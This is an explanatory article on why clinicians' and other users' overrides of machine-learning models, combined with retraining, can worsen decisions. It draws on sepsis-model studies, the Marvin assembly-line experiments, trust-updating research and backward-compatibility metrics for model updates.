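# Why human overrides of a machine-learning model can degrade its performance when the model is retrained

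## How people override a model, and what retraining changes

A machine-learning model is a program that derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. In medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, the model's output is often a suggestion, and a person makes the decision. People who use the same model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and in those cases they override it by replacing or adjusting its output. From time to time, the organisation behind the model retrains, or updates, it by fitting it again on new or additional data and putting the new version into use.

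Overriding a model and retraining it are both meant to reduce mistakes, but together they can add some. The overrides end up in the next version's training data, and that version makes mistakes in different places from the ones people have learned to watch.

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic health records, most commonly to predict inpatients' risks, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office. One such product, the Epic Sepsis Model from the health-records company Epic, rates every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a scale from 0 to 100. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and a rebuilt version 2 in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the change at four US health systems.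 Each switched its live alerts from version 1 to version 2, and nothing else in the clinical workflow changed.

### The accept-or-override cycle

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a person's work with a model as a cycle of four steps, using the recurring example of a doctor whose patient is about to leave hospital. First, the patient's case arrives. Second, a model predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days, and so suggests whether to offer a place in a costly outpatient programme. Third, the doctor accepts or overrides the suggestion. Fourth, an outcome may follow, from which the doctor learns more about when to trust the model.

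A real hospital also records the patient's data, the decision and the outcome. This record matters once anyone retrains the model, and it can be ambiguous. Suppose the doctor overrode a "low risk" prediction and enrolled the patient, who then stayed well. The record would look the same whether the programme worked or the model was right.

The cycle also simplifies by having the doctor either accept the suggestion in full or discard it. A real doctor might move a risk estimate part of the way towards their own, for example from 20% to 40%. The suggestion can also pull the doctor's own judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

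An override can be more accurate than the model's prediction because the person and the model have different information. As Bansal and colleagues point out, a doctor may know that a patient is not taking the prescribed medicine even though the health record does not show it, while the model may have the latest test results and trends.

People can also learn when to override a model. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with the help of an imperfect AI called Marvin. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct suggestion, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for overriding Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so workers could not get better at the inspection itself, only at recognising when Marvin failed. Over the rounds, their earnings moved closer to the best possible.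 One worker, whose Marvin failed on every small circle, first learned to override on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant.

The game flatters overriding in one respect: an override always produced the right answer. A doctor who overrides has no such guarantee.

### What the model learns and what its user learns

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce for a case. For a sepsis score, the label is whether the patient had sepsis, which depends on the definition used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. They found 5,832 cases under a definition common in clinical research, 3,881 under one for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one for hospital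 quality reporting. Version 2 of the Epic model learns from the research definition. That definition requires evidence that a clinician suspected an infection, namely that they ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so the label depends partly on the clinician's decisions.

A model's learned concept is the rule it has in effect acquired for what counts as, say, a high-risk patient, and it can differ from what the developers intended. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers there evaluated version 1 of the sepsis score on 77,000 hospitalised adults. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis,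 and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicion from the tests and treatments in the record. If so, its learned concept was closer to "a patient whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis" than to "a patient about to develop it".

Retraining can change what a model has learned even when its output keeps the same name and format. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 of the sepsis model still ranked patients correctly 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the health system, when they used only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis. Version 1 did not maintain its performance on that test. This suggests that the two versions use different rules to produce scores on the same 0-to-100 scale.

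The error boundary separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. It differs from the line between the patients the model classifies as high-risk and those it classifies as low-risk. In Bansal and colleagues' hypothetical example, a readmission model is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, and right about everyone else. Real error boundaries are fuzzier. A model might be wrong about 90% of the younger patients with low blood pressure and right about the other 10%, for reasons the doctor cannot see.

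A person's mental model is their belief about where the error boundary lies, and it guides when they override. The doctor using the readmission model might believe that it fails on all young patients, which is too broad, and so reject good advice. Or she might notice only the failures on young women with low blood pressure, which is too narrow, and so accept bad advice about young men.

### Why organisations retrain, and why a better average is not enough

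The main reason to retrain a model is that conditions change from those in its training data, which researchers call dataset shift. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives several causes. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Richer people may move into the neighbourhood and bring different diseases. A celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more people to be tested for a rare condition. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, call dataset shift a well-documented source of falling accuracy in clinical models. The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be taken out of service during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could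 not handle the change in patients.

More data is another reason. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals trained version 2 of the sepsis model on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters before trying it out.

Deploying a repaired model can take from hours to weeks after a shift is detected, according to *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026). Until then, people have to catch the model's mistakes themselves, so they form new habits of overriding it just before the update that is meant to make those habits unnecessary.

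A retrained model usually has to show higher average accuracy than its predecessor before anyone deploys it, but average accuracy doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with the readmission model. A doctor works for a year with a version that is 95% accurate and learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these errors and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

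Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the old version of the model makes 50 wrong predictions and the new version makes 20. The doctor had learned to catch 40 of the old version's errors and made no mistakes of her own, so 10 wrong decisions remained. If all 20 of the new version's errors concern elderly patients, whose predictions she accepts without checking, at least 20 decisions will now be wrong, twice as many as before, even though the model makes fewer than half as many errors. She may also keep overriding the model where the old version used to fail. The new version is correct in those cases, so any mistake she makes there adds another wrong decision.

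A new error, or negative flip, is a case that the old model got right and the retrained one gets wrong. A compatible update makes few or no new errors, so trust in the old model stays justified. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a new model will get right the cases its predecessor got right. It minimises a quantity that depends on the labels and the new model's predictions, not on the previous version. Small differences in the data can therefore greatly change which cases the model gets wrong. Hatherley notes that even the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different result. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) connects new errors with forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old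 tasks as it trains on new ones, and warns that aggregate scores overlook such partial losses. Version 2 of the sepsis model beat version 1 on every measure at all four health systems, but there may still be patients whom only version 1 would have flagged.

Users have little chance of working out how or why an update changed a model's behaviour, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and receives two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot see why they differ, and the newer diagnosis is not necessarily better.

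The same score can mean different things when a model is tuned on different patients. Each health system in Wong and colleagues' study tuned version 2 on its own patients, and the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moved from Atlanta to Michigan and kept her old sense of which scores are worrying would miss many patients.

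### Two routes to harm

"Performance" can mean the accuracy of the model's own output, or it can mean team performance, the quality of the final decisions that the person and model make together. Overrides and retraining can damage either one in different ways.

Overrides can make the model itself worse when they enter its training data. Suppose a sepsis score flags a patient, but the doctor disagrees and orders neither a culture nor antibiotics. Under the research definition, that patient cannot count as a sepsis case, even if the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their own case count leaves out anyone who never received treatment. The record is correct if the doctor was right, but if she was wrong, the next version of the model learns from a sepsis case labeled as not sepsis.

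Correct decisions can also mislead a model. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recounts a 1990s study in which a rule-learning program concluded that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. They did die less often, because doctors considered them to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. No one was overriding a model in that case, but an override that leads to treatment has the same kind of effect on the data. More generally, Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that when people change their behaviour in response to a model, simply retraining it on recent data can settle on a worse model than others that were available.

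In the mismatch route, the model improves but the person's overrides no longer fit it, so the team performs worse. The doctor with the readmission model is an example. This can happen even when the training data is sound. A vendor could train the new version on records from other hospitals, which this doctor's overrides never affected, and she would still trust it in the wrong places. One form of mismatch is double correction, in which the person keeps applying a correction that the retrained model has already absorbed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a physician does not realise that a recommendation already takes key test results into account and adds their weight a second time.

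Testing the model on its own would reveal damage by the data route, provided that the overrides had not distorted the test labels. It would not reveal damage by the mismatch route, because the model itself has improved and the damage appears only in the final decisions. Cleaner training data would help a model that has learned from bad labels, but a doctor with an outdated mental model would need retraining instead.

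### Why the harm can go unnoticed

Overrides often help. The doctor was doing her job well when she corrected 40 of the old model's 50 errors, and an organisation that forbade overrides would have lost those corrections. The same habit becomes harmful only after the model is updated, although it looks the same to an observer.

The problem may not show up in the usual accuracy figures either, because the labels used to calculate them depend on what people did. Wong and colleagues note that in their own study, alerts from version 2 may have prompted clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics. This would have created more recorded sepsis cases among the patients the model had flagged, and so inflated its measured accuracy. They think the effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis cases did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version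 1.

Users also don't reliably notice when a system deteriorates. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks people's trust in an AI system while they use it, recorded 25 events in which the system got worse. In 16 of them, the user's trust did not change, and experts did no better than non-experts. The sample is small and the events were not updates to a familiar model, but they give little reason to expect that users will report the problem.

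Many overrides also go unexplained. The opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes the "silent override", in which clinicians learn to ignore recommendations they find unreliable. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. Whoever retrains the model has to work from a log of unanswered alerts, which does not show whether a doctor judged an alert to be wrong or never read it.

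## Experiments with people: what happens to overrides after an update

A hospital's log rarely shows whether an override was right. In an experiment, the researchers choose where the model fails and when it changes, so they can check every override against the correct answer. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues replaced a model while people were working with it.

### An update halfway through a game

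The study used the assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin, with 150 rounds per game. Workers could see some features of the invented objects, such as shape, colour and size, but not their contents, which Marvin could use. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first.

Participants again earned 4 cents for a correct acceptance, lost 16 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for an override. At 80% accuracy, accepting everything would earn nothing on average, because the expected gain of 0.80 × 4 cents equals the expected loss of 0.20 × 16 cents. Overriding everything would also earn nothing, so participants had to learn where Marvin failed to make money.

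At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. The workers were in three groups, and the new version failed in different places for each:

- In the "same error boundary" group, it failed on the same kind of object as before.
- In the "compatible" group, it failed on only some of the objects that the old version got wrong. If the old Marvin failed on blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares.
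- In the "incompatible" group, it also failed on objects that the old version got right.

Scores rose while workers learned the original error boundary, then levelled off. The update disrupted their work, and scores levelled off again once they had adjusted. Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than workers who had no update, even though their new Marvin was more accurate. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to workers having to learn a new error boundary. Compatible updates improved team performance.

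New errors are the most likely reason for the difference between the compatible and incompatible groups, because in both groups accuracy rose by the same amount and the description of Marvin's failures grew from two features to three. The comparison between the incompatible group and workers who had no update is harder to interpret, because the incompatible group had to learn a boundary that was both new and longer to describe.

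### What it costs to keep an old rule

We can calculate from the pay scheme how much money an outdated mental model costs. The figures that follow are illustrative, not results from the study.

A worker who knows the old boundary perfectly accepts Marvin's suggestion on 80% of objects and overrides it on the rest, so she earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. Suppose the update is as incompatible as possible, with all of the new version's errors (15% of cases) falling on objects where she trusts Marvin. If she keeps her old rule, she still overrides the 20% of objects that the old version got wrong, and earns nothing on them although Marvin now gets them right. The 80% she accepts now include all of Marvin's mistakes, so she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. If she relearns the boundary, she earns 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents.

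Average earnings in cents per round:

| What the worker does | Old version (80% accurate) | Compatible update (85%) | Fully incompatible update (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overrides where the old version failed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Overrides where the new version fails | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update, a newcomer who accepts everything earns five times as much as an experienced worker who keeps acting on her thorough knowledge of the old version. After the compatible update, the experienced worker loses nothing by keeping her old rule, but she misses out on an extra 0.2 cents a round.

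Most real updates would fall between these extremes. If a worker keeps her old rule, and new errors on objects where she accepts Marvin's recommendation make up a share *e* of all cases, she earns 3.2 − 20*e* cents a round, because each of those errors turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. The formula does not include the new version's overall accuracy, because she gains nothing from any improvement, however large, on the objects where she still overrides Marvin.

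The harsh penalty increases the loss, but the worker with the outdated rule would earn less after the update even with a milder one. If a wrong acceptance cost 4 cents instead of 16, her earnings would still fall from 3.2 to 2.0 cents a round.

She also has to learn the new rule quickly to benefit from the update. Compared with keeping the old version, each round on the outdated rule costs her 3 cents and each round on the new rule gains her only 0.2 cents, so she needs 15 rounds on the new rule to make up for one on the old. With 75 rounds left, she would have to switch within four rounds to come out ahead.

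People learn much more slowly than that. In their companion study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues traced the decisions of the worker whose Marvin failed on small circles, and she made most of her mistakes before about round 45. Because real workers learn gradually and a real incompatible update may leave part of the old boundary in place, the loss per round would usually be smaller than in the worst case.

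### Which error boundaries people can learn

How fast a person recovers from an update depends partly on how hard the model's pattern of errors is to learn. The companion study had no update, but it varied the shape of Marvin's error boundary, with 25 workers in each condition. Workers scored higher when one rule described all the failures, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

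Adding a feature to a single rule had the opposite effect. Scores were higher when Marvin failed on a narrower class of object, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. This makes it less likely that the incompatible group in the update study did badly just because its new boundary had three features. That explanation remains possible, though, because Bansal and colleagues also describe boundaries with fewer features as easier to learn.

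Workers found irregular failures much harder to learn than regular ones. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted a description and right on all others, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the description and on 15% of those that did not, the share stayed close to 50%.

The pay scheme may explain this. Accepting is worthwhile whenever Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. On objects where it is right 85% of the time, a worker who accepts gains 1 cent a round on average, but loses 16 cents about one time in seven. After a few such losses, she might easily conclude that Marvin cannot be trusted on those objects.

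The study probably overstates how well people learn, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam. Some of those workers may have tried honestly but never found the rule.

When a real model has a fuzzy error boundary, the people who work with it learn less about where it fails, so an update makes less of their knowledge obsolete. But they will also find it harder to tell a new pattern of errors from the random errors they are used to. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of errors affect people.

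### How far people revise their beliefs

To relearn a boundary, a person has to change her mind about the model, and several newer experiments measure how readily people do so.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's advice suddenly got worse after 20 of 30 trials. Participants' final choice was an advantageous move 70% of the time in trials 11 to 20, 21% in the five trials after the change, and 33% in the last five. The change had little effect on the answers participants gave before they saw any advice, so the damage came from how they used the advice. Of the 48 participants whose earlier performance was good enough for a comparison, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their previous level.

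Participants may not have been able to recover fully, because they no longer had the good advice that had supported their earlier scores. The experiment also made the change unusually easy to detect. After a typical update, most of the model's answers are as good as before or better, and the new errors may be confined to one kind of case.

A person's beliefs about a model can also lag behind the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the rule. A person who has seen a model fail may therefore keep treating it as unreliable even after it gives many correct answers. If an update fixes an old weakness, that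 person would keep overriding the model after the overrides had stopped helping.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the average combines two kinds of response. The 240 participants had each completed ten trials with an AI on each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

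A slope of 1 would mean that ratings moved exactly as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The slope was 0.494 across all the trials that the researchers could compare with the rule, and 0.949 when they looked only at ratings that changed. So people mostly left their rating where it was, rather than adjusting it slightly every time, and when they did move it, they moved it about as far as the rule prescribes.

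Biswas and colleagues caution that selecting only the ratings that changed is bound to make people look more responsive, and that an unchanged rating does not prove an unchanged belief. A participant may have rounded to a familiar number, grown tired of the slider or changed her mind too slightly to report it. Still, the participants who never changed a rating did not improve their estimates of the AI's accuracy, even though the feedback they saw was just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task, while the other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

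People were more likely to change their rating when feedback differed more from their existing belief. They also changed their ratings somewhat more often in the first three trials of a task than later. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted who would leave their ratings unchanged throughout a task. It would therefore be hard to identify in advance which staff will hold on to an old view of a model.

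People may change their beliefs about an AI without changing how they use it. Biswas and colleagues distinguish people who ignore the feedback, people who adjust too little, and people who adjust their beliefs but keep relying on the AI as before. The third group matters for overrides that have become habits. A doctor might agree, if asked, that the new readmission model is better with young patients, and still overrule it for the next young patient.

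### Why long experience slows revision

Even someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly could be slow to adapt to an update. The version of the rule that these researchers used treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations. If that belief is *p* and it carries the weight of *S* observations, then after *c* correct answers and *f* failures the new belief should be:

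(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Someone who has seen a model get seven of ten cases right should lower her estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 7/11, or 64%, after one more failure. The more cases she has seen, the less one failure should change her estimate.

Suppose the doctor using the readmission model has seen it get 190 of 200 predictions for elderly patients right. An update then lowers its accuracy on elderly patients to 80%, and 4 of its next 20 predictions for them are wrong. According to the formula, she should now estimate its accuracy at 206 out of 220, or 94%, only slightly below her earlier estimate of 95%.

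The formula assumes that the model's accuracy never changes, so it gives the 200 old cases the same weight as the new ones. This is sensible until the model is updated. The doctor should then discount the old cases heavily, but she can only do so if she knows or suspects that something has changed. Otherwise, she adjusts slowly because she is reasoning correctly from outdated evidence.

People can also learn corrections that are not simple. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether to believe an AI that displayed its confidence in each answer. In some of the four conditions, the displayed confidence was a systematically distorted or even inverted guide to accuracy. Participants' decisions improved with practice in every condition, as they in effect learned to correct for the distortion where there was one.

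This skill would become a liability if an update repaired the confidence signal. A person who had learned to distrust the model's most confident answers would keep distrusting them after they had become its best ones. She would be correcting for a fault that the update had already fixed, and the better she had learned to make that correction, the more errors she would make.

### How correcting a model affects trust in it

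Overriding a model may itself change what people believe about it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested this with 153 online workers who reviewed a system that finds human faces in photographs. The workers saw three rounds of 30 images. Some could correct the system by deleting the boxes it had drawn or adding new ones, and the researchers told them that it would learn from these corrections between rounds. The others only marked each answer as right or wrong.

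The researchers only pretended that the model was learning. They had prepared all its answers by hand, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make the updates seem real. For some workers, the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%. For others it stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images, so only the timing of the errors differed.

Workers who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than workers who did not, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their corrections. The workers did notice the improvement, since those who saw accuracy rise gave clearly more positive answers than the rest when asked directly how the system had changed. Making corrections had no detectable effect on those answers.

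Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Workers spent more time and effort on the mistakes than on the correct answers, so they may have remembered the mistakes better. They may also have found the corrections a nuisance.

If the same happens at work, the people who have corrected a model most, and so supplied the most data for retraining it, could be the slowest to trust the improved version. The experiment gives only modest support for this. The chance to make corrections had a small effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The experiment measured trust with a questionnaire and did not test whether people would override the model more often. Workers also had to review every image, whereas a doctor can often ignore a suggestion without correcting it.

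### Knowing a model well and checking it less

Another drawback of an accurate mental model is that people who have one may check less. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), asked 80 people to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city with the help of two AI agents, one for each resource. Each agent summarised the same information about flooding and no-go areas in a map. For half of the participants, the agents handled this information the same way and showed identical maps. For the other half, the agents were incompatible and their maps conflicted. Within each half, the researchers told 20 people how the agents worked together and how this affected the maps, and did not tell the other 20.

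When the maps conflicted, the uninformed participants made better decisions on average over the 12 tasks. They also looked at more information and took longer. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made them more vigilant, while the explanation at first gave the informed participants an "illusion of understanding". The informed participants accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but they were no better at judging which suggestions to accept.

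The researchers also argue that an accurate mental model helps people over time, because only the informed participants improved significantly from task to task. The evidence for this is weak. The informed participants' scores rose by about 1.0 percentage point per task, against 0.6 for the uninformed, but each figure has a standard error of 0.4, so the two groups may have improved at the same rate.

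The incompatibility in this experiment was between two agents working at the same time, which limits what we can learn from it about updates. Participants could see two maps that disagreed, a strong hint that something was wrong, and one of the maps was always correct. When a hospital replaces a model, the doctor normally sees only the new version's output, so she has no visible disagreement to prompt her to check. If people check a model less once they know it well, she may be checking least when the update arrives.

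### From a game to a job

In most of these experiments, people found out at once whether the AI had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this immediate feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to argue for the correct answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

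When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. People who cannot see such evidence may never learn that an updated model has begun to fail.

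Feedback at work is often late or missing. The doctor with the readmission model has to wait 30 days for each outcome, and some outcomes are ambiguous even then. Relearning that took 45 rounds in a game could take her many months. The experiments gave quick feedback, so they probably make recovery from an update look easier than it is at work.

Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the harm. The participants were mostly paid online workers, with some students, and nobody in the Marvin game could judge an object for themselves. A doctor can examine the patient and may catch a new error because the suggestion makes no medical sense. On the other hand, a needless override in the game cost a worker only 4 cents in missed pay, while a needless override by a doctor may replace a correct prediction with a mistake.

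The experiments were also short. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants spent about 14 minutes on the task, and Narayanan and Feigh designed their experiment to fit within an hour. People who use a model for years have deeper habits to unlearn, but they also have more time to benefit after unlearning them. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model changes.

In the cents-per-round example, if the worker kept her old rule for 45 rounds after the fully incompatible update, she would fall 135 cents behind where the old version would have left her. At a gain of 0.2 cents a round, she would need another 675 rounds to catch up. If the developer made another equally incompatible update before then, she would start losing money again.

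## Tests on stored data: how far retraining moves a model's errors, and how to limit it

In the Marvin game, the researchers decided how many new errors an update would make. To measure how many ordinary retraining makes, researchers train an old and a new version of a model on past records, run both on a separate set of cases with known answers, and compare the results case by case. Such tests can cover tens of thousands of cases, but none of the tests in this section involved users, so we can only infer how the new errors would affect people from experiments like the Marvin game.

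### Scoring an update

Written as a formula, the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues is:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version of a model gets the first eight of ten cases right. Two possible updates each get nine right:

| Version | Cases it gets wrong | Accuracy | New errors | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
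| Old version | 9 and 10 | 80% | – | – |
| Update A | 10 | 90% | 0 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Update B | 1 | 90% | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

Update B's score of 0.875 is the lowest possible for these accuracies, although it looks high. A model's new errors cannot outnumber its total errors, so the score cannot fall below (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) / old accuracy, which here is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If the new version's errors fell at random, the score would on average equal its accuracy, 0.9. A compatibility score is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies.

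For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues add a second score in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, which is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. This score is 1 for update A and 0 for update B.

Papers also report the rate of new errors, but they use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of new errors by all cases, which gives 10% for update B. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 12.5%. This second rate equals one minus the compatibility score.

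All these measures count every new error equally, whether or not it would mislead a user. Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower kind of compatibility. An update is "locally compatible" with a user's mental model if it makes no new errors in the cases where she trusts the model. If a doctor already overrides the model in cases like case 1, update B does her no harm there. A developer with thousands of users can hardly track when each of them trusts the model, so in practice developers count all new errors. That count is an upper limit on the number that could mislead any one user.

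### How many new errors retraining makes

Bansal and colleagues tested models that predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a borrower will fail to repay and whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained the old version of each model on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network.

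The "ranking" columns show how often the model gives a higher risk to someone who had the outcome than to someone who did not. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Prediction | Type of model | Old ranking | New ranking | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
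| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the ranking, but each one made errors on at least 24% of the cases the old version got right, and the worst did so on 60%.

That worst case should be interpreted with caution. With a compatibility of 0.40, the new version can be more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be right more often than that, because most patients survive. The low score may therefore be largely due to the cutoff each version used to separate "will die" from "will survive", which doesn't affect the ranking figures. An increase from 200 to 5,000 training examples is also larger than most updates to a model already in use.

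New errors appear even when the data doesn't change. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.5%, and the second model misclassified 5.5% of the cases the first had classified correctly. Yan and colleagues found the same thing in large image classifiers. Two copies of one network, trained from different starting points, were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of these disagreements were new errors, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the test images without improving average accuracy.

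A much more accurate model can also introduce new errors. Yan and colleagues found that ResNet-152 got about 3% of images wrong that AlexNet, an early and far less accurate image classifier, had got right.

### Which cases become new errors

Many new errors are cases that were already close calls before retraining. In Srivastava and colleagues' credit test, new errors tended to occur where the models had little confidence. In some cases, though, one of the models was highly confident. These errors are more worrying because users have most reason to rely on confident answers.

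New errors are also linked to forgetting during training. A model goes through its training examples many times and can get a case right on one pass but wrong on the next. In one comparison, Srivastava and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 such lapses for cases that became new errors, against 0.6 for cases that both models got right after training. A single retraining broke only a few per cent of the 1,973 test cases, but over 25 pairs of models, about 800 of them (40%) became a new error at least once. A user would therefore have had trouble guessing which cases would break next.

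Wrong labels do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of case. Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then retrained it on a larger set after reversing many of the labels on reviews containing the word "comedy". With 47% of those labels reversed, these reviews made up 59.5% of the new errors, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. When slightly fewer labels were reversed, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for reviews containing "comedy", so a developer who only checked accuracy for each class would have missed the decline.

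Another test involved software that reads printed characters. The researchers retrained it on five times as much data, but with 25% of the labels swapped between easily confused characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter o. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, even though its labels were unchanged.

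The researchers imagined a finance department that uses the software to check receipts against a list of fake company names, such as "Nlke". The estimated chance of misreading at least one letter of that name rose from 55% with the old version to 86% with the new one. The department had based its list on what the old version could read, much as a doctor bases her habits on when a model can be trusted.

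Overrides could introduce the same concentrated noise, because people override a model mainly in the kinds of case where they distrust it. If many of those overrides are wrong and are used as training labels, the retrained model will get worse on those cases first.

### Compatibility for risk lists

A compatibility score based on right and wrong answers needs a threshold, such as "alert the doctor if the risk is above 30%". Many hospitals use risk scores without one, for example to decide which patients to see first. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) therefore proposes a score based on pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the patient who had the outcome a higher risk. The score is the share of the old version's correctly ordered pairs that the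 new version also orders correctly.

In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version orders 26 pairs correctly and the new version 28, but the new version gets one of the original 26 wrong. The update's rank-based compatibility is therefore 25/26, or 0.96. On the older measure, with a threshold set for each version, the same update scores 8/9, or 0.89. In another example, both versions order every pair correctly, yet the older measure gives 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the new version's threshold.

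The older measure still suits a model that sends alerts above a fixed threshold, because moving that threshold changes what its users see. Ötles and colleagues recommend the rank-based measure when people work from a ranking. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score, or how closely either measure matches what clinicians expect of a model.

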